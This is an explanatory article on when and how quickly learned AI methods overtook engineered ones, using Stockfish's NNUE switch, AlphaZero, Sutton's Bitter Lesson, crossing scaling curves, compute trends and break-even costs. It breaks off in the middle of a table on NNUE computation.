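# How quickly and how abruptly learned methods have replaced engineered ones in AI

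## What counts as a changeover from an engineered to a learned method?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for jobs that otherwise take human judgement, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Since the 1950s, researchers have used both engineered methods, in which a computer applies expert knowledge written down as rules or equations, and learned methods, in which a program works out how to do the job from examples. In many fields, engineered methods gave better results for decades before learned methods overtook them. Chess programs, speech recognisers and predictors of protein structure have all gone through this changeover, and weather forecasting is partway through it. Engineered methods lasted much longer in some fields than in others, and comparing the cases requires care in establishing what happened in each and when.

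### Rules and training on one small task

Suppose a housing company gets a few hundred messages a day and has to send each one to the billing desk or the repairs desk. An employee could write rules for this. A message containing "invoice" goes to billing, one containing "leak" goes to repairs, and one containing both goes to repairs. The employee adds another rule when tenants complain about lost messages, and after a year there are two hundred rules. This is an *engineered method*, meaning that people wrote down the knowledge that decides the outcome.

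The company could instead take 5,000 old messages and a record of which desk ended up dealing with each. A short program gives every word a weight, which starts at zero. For each message, it adds up the weights of the words, and a total above zero means billing. When the answer is wrong, the program shifts the weights of that message's words slightly towards the right answer. It goes through all the messages repeatedly, in a process called *training*. By the end, "invoice" has a large positive weight although nobody typed one in, and "Tuesday" may have a negative one because the plumber comes on Tuesdays and tenants write in about it. This is a *learned method* because the knowledge that decides the outcome comes from training.

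A *neural network* is the same idea with many more sums. Each layer's weighted sums pass through a simple non-linear step and feed into the next layer, and training adjusts all the weights together. The examples don't have to come from people. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM built in the early 1990s, had about 30,000 weights and played 300,000 games against itself in a month. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program adjusted its weights after each game based on whether it won or lost.

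*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. A *benchmark* is a test that a field accepts as a standard way to compare methods. The housing company might set aside 1,000 messages that neither the rule-writer nor the training program has seen, and count the errors each method makes on them.

Many systems combine learned and engineered methods. If the company trains a classifier but keeps a written rule that sends anything from the fire department straight to repairs, it has a *hybrid system*, in which a learned part does one job and engineered parts do the rest. Even the purest classifier contains some human design. The one above adds up words and ignores their order because somebody assumed, before any training, that order hardly matters for this task. Such an assumption is a *prior*. Designers of image-recognition networks also commonly build in a prior,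 that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) uses a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to explain why priors are unavoidable. Without assumptions about where the data come from, no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks. A prior limits what training can find, whereas an engineered rule determines the answer. The distinction is sometimes unclear, so the definitions depend on where the *decisive* knowledge came from.

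A learned method can still be narrow. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it: the builders of a protein-folding system may need to know less and less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on protein folding.

### Search uses compute without learning

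A chess program can use an enormous amount of compute without learning anything. *Search* means trying out courses of action inside the computer before choosing one. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Programmers call this procedure minimax, and a refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the result. The scores come from an *evaluation function*, which might add points for a rook and subtract them for an exposed king. This function holds most of the program's chess knowledge, and searching even a billion positions does not change it.

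Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, worked this way. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) describes its main algorithm as alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function, meaning one built from rules of thumb. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the victory to "brute force computing power", and the designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference give an average speed of 200 million positions per second. But the same slides rank chip speed as "secondary" and state the aim of putting every evaluation term from the chess books into the hardware, along with extra terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that the team had emphasised speed at first. The finished machine combined very fast search with a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge.

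Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov was not a changeover in this sense, because a machine overtook a person and no learned method displaced an engineered one. Hand-written chess knowledge was not displaced until at least about twenty years later. IBM's history of games in AI calls Deep Blue a "game-learning system", which is wrong in the sense that matters here.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess program that is nearly the opposite of Deep Blue. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. Then they trained a neural network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the best predicted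 score, without examining any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2940 for Stockfish with a second and a half per position.

Here the search happened before play. Producing the training ratings took the equivalent of 8,864 days of unparallelized Stockfish computation, and training stored an approximation of the results in the network's weights. Search during play still adds a lot. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the learned player Leela Chess Zero scored 2292 when it played its network's top-ranked move, and 2858 when it added a tree search of 400 simulations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits a newer Leela network with grandmaster strength from its move rankings alone, although the only human match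 it reports is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, well below grandmaster level.

"Computers got faster and won" can describe two different events. Faster hardware can let an engineered program search deeper using the same hand-written knowledge. It can also allow enough training to make that knowledge unnecessary, and only this second case counts as a changeover.

### Four dates and two intervals

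The replacement of the hand-written evaluation function in Stockfish, a free chess engine maintained by volunteers, is unusually well documented. According to the Chessprogramming wiki (2023), the programmer Hisayori Noda adapted a small neural network design called NNUE to Stockfish in 2019 from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. On 6 August 2020 the developers merged it into the main code, where either the network or the hand-written function could supply scores to the same alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast test games the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. This is a lead of about 93 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to scoring about 64%. Despite this lead, the developers left the network off by default.

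Later that month, Stockfish's developers switched the default to a hybrid. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the network scored positions where material was fairly balanced and the hand-written function scored the lopsided ones, which made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September 2020, put the network into the version that ordinary users download. The developers did not delete the hand-written function until Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

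Four dates capture a history like this one. The *incumbent* is the method a field relies on before a challenger overtakes it.

| Date | What happens | Stockfish's evaluation function |
|---|---|---|
| First serious learned attempt | Somebody builds a learned method for the job and tries it in earnest | 2019 |
| Benchmark crossover | A learned method first beats the best incumbent on the field's accepted test | August 2020 |
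| Deployment crossover | The learned method becomes the default in systems people use | September 2020 |
| Removal | Developers delete the engineered component from the leading systems | February 2024 |

The *holdout period* runs from the first serious learned attempt to the benchmark crossover, about a year for Stockfish's evaluation. The *replacement period* runs from the benchmark crossover to the removal of the engineered method, which took another three and a half years. Both periods apply to a single component. Stockfish's search is still engineered, so the program remains a hybrid even though its evaluation is now fully learned.

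Using a single date for the changeover leaves out most of this history. If the date is August 2020, the change looks instantaneous, a single patch worth more than 80 Elo points. Programmers seem to have removed their chess knowledge slowly, in stages, if the date is February 2024. Both descriptions are true of the same software, so people who disagree about whether learned methods arrive "suddenly" may be measuring different things.

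The first date is the least certain of the four because someone has to judge which attempts were serious. The one-year holdout also applies to only one engine. TD-Gammon came before Deep Blue, so learned attempts at game programs go back decades, and the holdout for chess as a whole is far longer than a year.

A benchmark crossover can also mislead readers about which part of a hybrid system produced the result. Rezaee's review compares two kinds of learned method, general language models and specialised networks, but its warning also applies when a learned method replaces an engineered one. It separates eight senses in which one system might "replace" another. Equal accuracy is one, and it does not guarantee equal running cost or equal reliability on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment that Rezaee describes, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting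 systems built around one. What remained did as well or better in most comparisons, and training and running time fell by up to a factor of a thousand. The original scores were genuine, but the language model was not responsible for them.

Rezaee argues that when a specialised component disappears from view, its built-in structure often moves to another part of the system. Something similar happened in chess. Ruoss and colleagues note that the network in Stockfish 16 was trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. Deleting the old evaluation function therefore did not remove everything its programmers had put into it. The new evaluation still counts as learned, because training set its weights, but part of what it learned was the output of an engineered method.

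### Sutton's claim

The best-known general account of these changeovers is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Rich Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from the rewards that follow their actions. He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation" end up far ahead of the alternatives (Sutton, 2019). People quote the essay loosely.

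In Sutton's account, search and learning win in "the long run" over methods into which researchers have built their own understanding of the problem, because search and learning seem to keep improving however much compute they get. Sutton says that the exponentially falling cost of computation makes massively more compute available over a time slightly longer than a typical research project, though the essay's examples take decades. A researcher who treats the available compute as fixed has little to improve a system with except domain knowledge, which helps at first. Later that knowledge stops helping and even gets in the way, because it complicates a method in ways that make extra compute harder to use. A system that relies on search and learning, often weaker at the start, then overtakes the one built on domain knowledge.

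Sutton gives no rule for when this happens and does not say that it happens abruptly. He also does not require learned systems to be free of priors, and acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution (the assumption about shapes and positions described above) and certain other invariances. The ICLR Blogposts essay *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is much closer to what Sutton wrote, but people disagree about whether language models, which train on human writing, fit even that reading.

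Sutton's first example, the 1997 chess match, can support only the part of his claim about search, since he grants that learning played no big role in Deep Blue. Even that support is weaker than he makes it sound, because the designers put so much book knowledge on the chip. Changeovers from engineered to learned methods test the part about learning.

"In the long run" also makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always answer that a surviving engineered method has not yet faced a learned method with enough compute. Sutton's stated reason is easier to test. If cheap computation drives the changeovers, benchmark crossovers should come at about the time when the compute that the learned method needs becomes affordable, and the incumbent's progress should have slowed by then. A crossover that had to wait for a new dataset, or for an idea that would have run on older machines,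 would count against his explanation even though the learned method won. Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, raises a different objection, that a method which reduces the need for human ingenuity in one place increases it in others. If that is right, people who remove an engineered component should tend to add new hand-design elsewhere in the system.

Sutton based "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he already knew the outcomes. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are a fairer test of the lesson because most of the change in those fields came after he published it.

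## Why does a learned method start behind and then overtake?

Sutton explains the changeovers by claiming that expert knowledge gives a method low error at the start, but that a learned method's error falls more with each increase in compute. If both claims are true, the learned method overtakes at some level of compute, which we can find with simple algebra.

### Two curves that cross

A *scaling curve* plots a method's error or skill against the compute or data it gets. Many measured curves come close to a *power law*, in which every doubling of compute cuts the error by the same percentage. If both methods follow power laws, the incumbent's error is a × C^−α and the learned method's error is b × C^−β, where C is compute in multiples of what the field has at the start. Then a and b are the errors at the start, when C equals 1, and α and β set how steeply the errors fall.

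The learned method starts behind, so b is larger than a. A new network contains almost no knowledge of the task, and there is too little compute at first to teach it much, while the engineered method's rules work from the start. The learned method also improves faster, so β is larger than α. In chess, extra compute only deepens an engineered program's search, but it can also improve a learned program's evaluation of positions.

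The curves cross where the two errors are equal:

a × C^−α = b × C^−β

Multiplying both sides by C^β and dividing by a gives C^(β−α) = b/a. Taking the root gives the crossing point:

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

Suppose the incumbent starts by getting 30% of cases wrong and has an error of 0.30 × C^−0.05, while the learned method starts by getting every case wrong and has an error of 1.0 × C^−0.15. Each doubling of compute then cuts the incumbent's error by 3.4% and the learned method's by 9.9%. The ratio b/a is 3.33 and the exponents differ by 0.10, so the errors are equal at C* = 3.33^10, or about 1.7 × 10^5. Reaching that point takes 17.4 doublings, which is about 35 years if compute doubles every two years and about 9 years if it doubles every six months.

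| Compute (multiples of the start) | Years, doubling every two years | Years, doubling every six months | Incumbent's error | Learned method's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 13 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 6.6 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 170,000 | 35 | 8.7 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 million | 47 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

At the slower pace, the learned method still makes twice as many errors as the incumbent after 13 years of steady progress. Anyone choosing a method for a five-year project at that point should have chosen the incumbent.

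The crossing point is very sensitive to the inputs. If the incumbent's developers respond by cutting its error by a fifth at every level of compute, from 0.30 to 0.24 at the start, C* grows by a factor of 1.25 to the tenth power, or about 9.3. This delays the crossing by 3.2 doublings, which is 6.4 years at the slower pace and 1.6 years at the faster one. A new learning algorithm that halves the learned method's error at every level of compute brings the crossing forward by ten doublings, or 20 years at the slower pace and 5 at the faster one. Small mistakes in estimating the slopes matter even more. If β is 0.12 instead of 0.15, the 35-year estimate becomes 50 years.

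Faster compute growth also makes the same crossing look more abrupt. For the learned method to go from 20% more errors than the incumbent to 20% fewer, compute has to grow about 58-fold. That takes 11.7 years if compute doubles every two years, and people in the field would probably call the change gradual. If compute doubles every six months, it takes 2.9 years, even though the methods are the same. Formal measures of discontinuity, discussed later, have to account for this.

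### How fast compute has grown

Both doubling times in the example are close to historical ones. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the training compute of 123 milestone systems. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months, although that figure is based on only 19 systems. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, with a range of four to nine. Compute doubled about every ten months in a separate group of very large models that began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, but Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 of these models and were not confident that they formed a distinct trend.

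The current rate is slightly faster. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November.

Most of this growth since 2010 has come from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, and less from falling prices, which Sutton gives as the main reason for the changeovers. Since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled only every 1.7 years. At that rate, a field with a fixed budget would wait about 30 years for the crossing in the example, while a laboratory that kept up with the frontier would reach it in seven and a half. So the date of a changeover can depend on when someone with a large budget becomes interested in the problem.

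The fast growth may not last. Longer training runs account for about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI expects their length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

### Crossings in data

The same algebra works if C stands for the number of training examples. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) cut training sets into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They looked for the best-fitting network for each portion and tested all the networks on the same held-out examples. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by between 5% and 22%.

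The power law did not hold for very small datasets. There, the networks did hardly better than guessing, and adding examples barely helped until there were enough of them. A team that tests a learned method in this range will see poor results and little improvement from more data.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that a neural translation system overtook an older phrase-based one as the training data grew. They trained both systems to translate English into Spanish, using between 0.4 million and 386 million words of translated text. The phrase-based system assembled its translations from stored pairs of phrases. They scored both systems with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

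When trained on the smallest portion of the data, the network scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The network translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. It caught up with the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data, and with all the data it led by 31.1 to 28.4. When Koehn and Knowles gave the phrase-based system another two billion words of Spanish, its score rose to 30.4, within 0.7 points of the network's.

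Phrase-based systems also learn their phrases from data, so this comparison was between two learned methods, one with much more human design. It is good evidence that a method with less built-in structure can start far behind and improve faster as data grows, but weaker evidence about how learned methods compare with rules that people wrote out in full. The less structured system's lead also depended on the test resembling the training text. When both systems trained on medical documents and translated legal ones, the phrase-based system scored 10.2 and the other 3.9. In speech recognition, too, the method with less built-in structure overtook the other as the amount of transcribed audio grew.

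Compute gets cheaper every year regardless of what any one field does, but people have to produce training examples such as translated sentences and solved protein structures. A field can have plenty of compute for decades and still be short of examples, in which case the release of one large dataset could trigger the switch to learned methods. Games are an exception because a program can use compute to generate its own data by playing against itself.

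### Repaying the cost of training

A learned method may not be worth using even if it has the lower error, because it must be trained before its first use. An engineered solver needs no training but solves each problem from scratch. If training costs T and each use then saves s compared with the engineered solver, the learned method breaks even after T/s uses, which is its *break-even volume*. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the same formula for choosing between two language models of equal quality, one of which costs more to train and less to run.

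*An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers in Combinatorial Optimization* (Afifi, 2026) measured break-even volume in energy. The solvers planned short routes for vehicles of limited capacity serving 50 or 100 customers. The incumbent was hybrid genetic search, an engineered method that repeatedly combines and improves candidate routes. Afifi trained neural networks on 200 rounds of 20,000 generated problems each, then tested every solver on 512 new ones. A solver qualified only if its routes were within 5% of the best known length, both on average and in nearly all cases.

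Training one network on a workstation to solve problems with 50 customers took 4.62 million joules. The network then used 6.6 joules per problem, while a ten-second genetic search used 40.7. At about 34 joules saved per problem, the total saving matched the energy used in training after roughly 135,000 problems.

But the ten-second search ran far longer than it needed to meet the 5% requirement. Afifi also ran the genetic search for only ten iterations, and it still met the requirement using 0.18 joules per problem. Every network that met the requirement used more than that, so none could ever make up for the energy used to train it. The routes were about equally good, averaging 1.8% longer than the best known for the network and 2.0% longer for the short search. The ten-second search used its extra energy to find routes that matched the best known ones.

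The result also depended on other settings. With 100 customers and standard 32-bit arithmetic, the network on the workstation used more energy than even the ten-second search. With less precise arithmetic it used less than that search, and it broke even after about a million problems. When Afifi relaxed the quality requirement to 10%, one fast network did beat the short search, after 103 million problems. The study covers only two sizes of artificial problem and two related networks, and it counts the computer's energy but not the vehicles' fuel, so it does not rank the methods in general. It does show that a learned method can easily look better than it should when the established method is run in a slow configuration. Retraining makes it harder for a network to break even, because a company whose problems change has to spend the training energy again.

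Learned methods overtake engineered ones on benchmarks and in deployment at different times, partly because of break-even volume. Learned methods have the advantage in work that people repeat millions of times with little change.

### Performance and compute in five fields

The longest records of how performance has followed compute come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). They studied five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

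| Field | Average gain with ten times the compute | Share of variation associated with compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error lower by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration at BP | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

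The protein result is based on five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues reviewed gave enough detail to estimate compute. They calculated the oil figures after removing a trend to account for the easy wells running out.

Thompson and colleagues interpret these associations as causal and give two reasons. First, engineers in all five fields have run experiments in which more compute improved the result. The US weather agency, for instance, can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two and check whether it gets better. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, presumably because they had seen such results.

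That is convincing evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain compute caused, because algorithms improved over the same period. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while their compute grew by 38% a year. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 270 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 242 from the fitted line. The line's slope could therefore include the effect of almost anything that improved steadily over those decades, including better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop processor from 1994.

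The chess figures also measure compute used for search, counted as positions examined per second during play. Most of the programs were engineered, so the 242 points mainly describe how the engineered methods' curve rose. The compute that matters most to a learned method is used in training, so the crossing-curves model simplifies by putting both kinds on one axis.

Even with perfect data, we might not be able to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because an algorithm's value can depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which largely replaced it. After they subtracted the error that no model could remove, the remaining error fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the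 Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with compute, and a small laboratory would have seen much less of it than a rich one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the ratio is about 77.

### Where the model's premises are weak

In the model, the incumbent's error keeps falling, and the record supports this better than Sutton's statement that built-in knowledge eventually "plateaus". The US weather agency used physical equations throughout the period from 1972 to 2017, and its three-day temperature error fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit to 3.0. Expressed as a power law, the forecasts in Thompson and colleagues' data improved with exponents of 0.02 to 0.04, slightly below the 0.05 in the worked example. If the incumbent's error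 in the example had stayed at 0.30, the crossing would have come after 23 years instead of 35, so a forecaster who assumes the old method has stopped improving will expect the changeover much too early.

A learned method's curve can flatten too. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to end at a floor of error that no amount of data removes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate of language models trained on rewards with an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. In the worked example, adding a floor of 0.05 to the learned method's error delays the crossing from 35 years to 49. With any floor above about 0.063, the learned method never catches up, regardless of compute. Early on, a curve with a floor can look almost the same as one without.

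New algorithms lower the error curves, but researchers disagree about whether they also change the slopes. Hestness and colleagues found that better networks lowered the error without changing the slope. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign of changing slopes in a statistical analysis of published models. The LSTM and Transformer experiments contradict both findings, because the two designs had different slopes. These experiments are more direct evidence, since Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same data and tuned them in the same way. But their largest model had only 29 million weights, and they acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. They estimate that new algorithms increased efficiency 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they changed the difference between the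 two slopes by a quarter in either direction.

Either kind of improvement can determine when a learned method overtakes an engineered one. Lowering the learned method's curve brings the crossing forward once, by a fixed number of doublings, while steepening it can produce a crossing that would not otherwise happen.

### How long is "ultimately"?

In notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects to the claim that general methods "ultimately" win, because the word could mean 5, 20 or 100 years and so doesn't help anyone choose a method for the next decade. He guesses that the approach of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play in 2017, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

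Nielsen offers no evidence for the guess, but the compute records support it. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaZero took 1.1 × 10^20 operations. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, the trend before 2010 ends at about 2 × 10^14 operations, half a million times less.

The best reply to Nielsen is that Sutton also gives a mechanism, which can be used to predict dates. Researchers can measure both curves while the learned method is still behind, estimate where they cross, and work out when compute will reach that point. In the worked example, the crossing takes nine years at the growth rates since 2010, which roughly matches Sutton's timescale of slightly more than a research project. At the growth rates of earlier decades, it would have taken most of a career, far longer than Sutton's timescale. A small error in a slope can shift the predicted date by fifteen years, so the reply answers Nielsen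 only where researchers have measured the slopes well.

Nielsen also thinks that hybrids often beat both pure approaches, and the model allows for this. Suppose a hybrid has an error of 0.5 × C^−0.10, between the other two in both starting point and slope. It passes the incumbent at about 27,000 times the starting compute, and the fully learned method passes it at about a million times. Between those two points, the hybrid is the best of the three. That period lasts ten and a half years if compute doubles every two years, and about two and a half if it doubles every six months.

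On some problems, a learned method never overtakes the engineered one. Nielsen mentions pocket calculators, which run procedures that people devised. The rules for addition already give the right answer every time, so a learned method could at best equal them.

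## How did chess and Go programs move from hand-written to learned evaluation?

For twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess engines still used hand-written evaluation functions. Programmers had been training evaluation functions since the 1990s, but learned methods seemed unlikely ever to catch up in chess. Go programs were far weaker than chess programs in those years, but once neural networks worked in Go, they replaced almost all other methods within about two years. The difference comes mostly from how the older programs judged a position when they stopped searching.

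### A small hand-written evaluation function

An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 turns counting both sides, according to Lai's *Giraffe* (2015). No computer can search all of that, so the choice of move depends heavily on the evaluation function. Suppose a programmer writes this one, measured in pawns and from White's point of view:

score = material + 0.1 × mobility + 0.5 × king safety

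Material is the value of White's pieces minus Black's, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Mobility is the number of legal moves White has minus the number Black has. King safety is the number of pawns missing in front of Black's king minus the number missing in front of White's.

White is choosing between move A, which wins a pawn, and move B, which improves a piece. Black has two sensible replies to each.

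| Line | Material | Mobility | King safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | +1 | −10 | −2 | −1.0 |
| A, second reply | +1 | −2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| B, first reply | 0 | +5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B, second reply | 0 | +4 | +1 | +0.9 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −1.0 and B is worth +0.5, and the program plays B. If the programmer had set the weights for mobility and king safety at a quarter of these values, the same search would have scored A at +0.5 and B at about +0.1, and the program would have taken the pawn.

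The function also gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen has captured a defended pawn, the program counts an extra pawn and misses the loss of the queen on the next move. Engines therefore keep searching through captures until the position is quiet before applying the function.

Real evaluation functions were much longer. Lai divides Stockfish's 2015 version into nine parts, including pawn structure, threats against undefended pieces, and space. When measuring a bishop's mobility, it did not count squares where an enemy pawn could capture the bishop. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning on test games, so data had some influence on this engineered method, but people still decided what the function measured.

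On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64, which a player could reach by winning 64 of 100 games and losing 36, or by winning 28 and drawing 72.

### Learned evaluators before 2017

Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess (1995) scored positions with a neural network trained to predict the result of the game from 175 hand-designed features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that NeuroChess won 13% of its games against the engine GNU Chess. A few years later KnightCap, whose network received a table of attacked and defended squares, reached human master level.

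Giraffe, which Lai wrote as a master's project in 2015, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Lai reports that its evaluation was about as good as those of the top engines, which used thousands of lines of hand-written chess patterns. But Giraffe as a whole played only at the level of an International Master, roughly the top 2% of rated tournament players, when an ordinary phone engine could beat any human. DeepChess, trained on human experts' games, reached grandmaster level a year later but was still far behind the best engines.

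The main obstacle was speed. All these programs used a learned evaluation inside an alpha-beta search, the method Deep Blue used, which has to score an enormous number of positions. If a network scores each position slightly more accurately but takes many times longer, the search looks several fewer moves ahead. Silver and colleagues say that network-based programs of this kind had been unable to compete with programs that used faster hand-written functions.

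Deep Blue's speed made up for its weaker judgement of positions. It examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov, by Lai's estimate, could examine no more than three to five, yet he lost the match by only two games to one, with three draws. A person's judgement of each position was therefore worth at least a 40-million-fold increase in search speed, so there was a great deal of room to improve the evaluation function.

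Hand-written evaluation was already better than Kasparov believed. During his match against Deep Blue, he suspected that a person had chosen one of the machine's moves, because it passed up a pawn to put its pieces on better squares. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, points out that other engines released in 1997 could also find the move, and that Kasparov later apologised.

Further improvement was difficult because programmers had to put chess knowledge into words. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, author of the engine Shredder, who asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move Shredder had made and was told, "Nah, you just don't play like that". A programmer cannot turn that answer into a rule, but an evaluation function can be learned from examples of good and bad positions alone.

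### AlphaZero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and a number predicting the result of the game. The program uses both in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows one line of play at a time through a growing tree. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The value of a move is the average of the network's predictions for the positions explored after it.

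AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess. In training it ran 800 of these simulations for every move and played 44 million games against itself. After each game, training shifted the network's predicted results towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves the search had explored most. The improved network then guided the next games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games.

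In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, as in the example above.

Many chess programmers thought the match unfair to Stockfish. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post from the same month, collects their objections. Stockfish had a fixed one minute per move, whether the move was obvious or critical. It played without its usual book of openings and tables of solved endgames. Its 64 processor threads shared one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluations, which may have weakened its deeper searches. DeepMind had also published only ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins.

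These objections cast more doubt on the size of AlphaZero's lead than on the lead itself. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a later match of 1,000. That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points, half the original margin. So 2017 is a reasonable date for the benchmark crossover in chess, 22 years after NeuroChess, although people still argue over whether Stockfish would have avoided defeat on better hardware.

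Chess players could not use AlphaZero because DeepMind did not release it. Volunteers reproduced the design as Leela Chess Zero, but it needed an expensive graphics card to run at a good speed. Most people with an ordinary computer still had good reason to use Stockfish and its hand-written evaluation.

### Why NNUE is fast enough

On the hardware of the AlphaZero match, each of Stockfish's 64 threads spent a little under a millionth of a second on a position. A network that took a tenth of a second would allow ten positions a second, too few for alpha-beta search. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer, designed a network called NNUE to work within this time limit. The name is the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

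Kaneko and Hoki trained a shogi evaluation with a million features on the moves of human experts, according to Silver and colleagues, and their work went into Bonanza, which won the 2013 computer championship. Klein writes that nobody reproduced AlphaZero for shogi as volunteers did for chess and Go. Shogi programmers who wanted a neural network therefore had to find one that worked with their existing search.

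Nasu's network takes a list of yes-or-no inputs, such as "my king is on e1 and my pawn is on a2". The list has one input for every combination of king square, piece type and piece square, which makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960. Stockfish's version had 41,024, including 64 left over from shogi. The network uses two such lists, one for each king, and turns each into 256 weighted sums.

Computing those sums in the ordinary way would take about 10.5 million multiplications for each king. But each input is either 0 or 1, and at most 30 are 1 at once, because a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The program can therefore skip the multiplication and add the weights for the pieces present.

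The program can save more computation by keeping the sums from the previous position. When a knight goes from b1 to c3, one input in each list switches off and another switches on. The program subtracts the old input's 256 weights and adds the new one's. A capture switches off one more input. When the search backs up to try a different move, the program reverses these steps.

| Way of computing the 256 sums for one king | Operations |
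|---|---|
| Multiply every input by its weights | 10.5 million |
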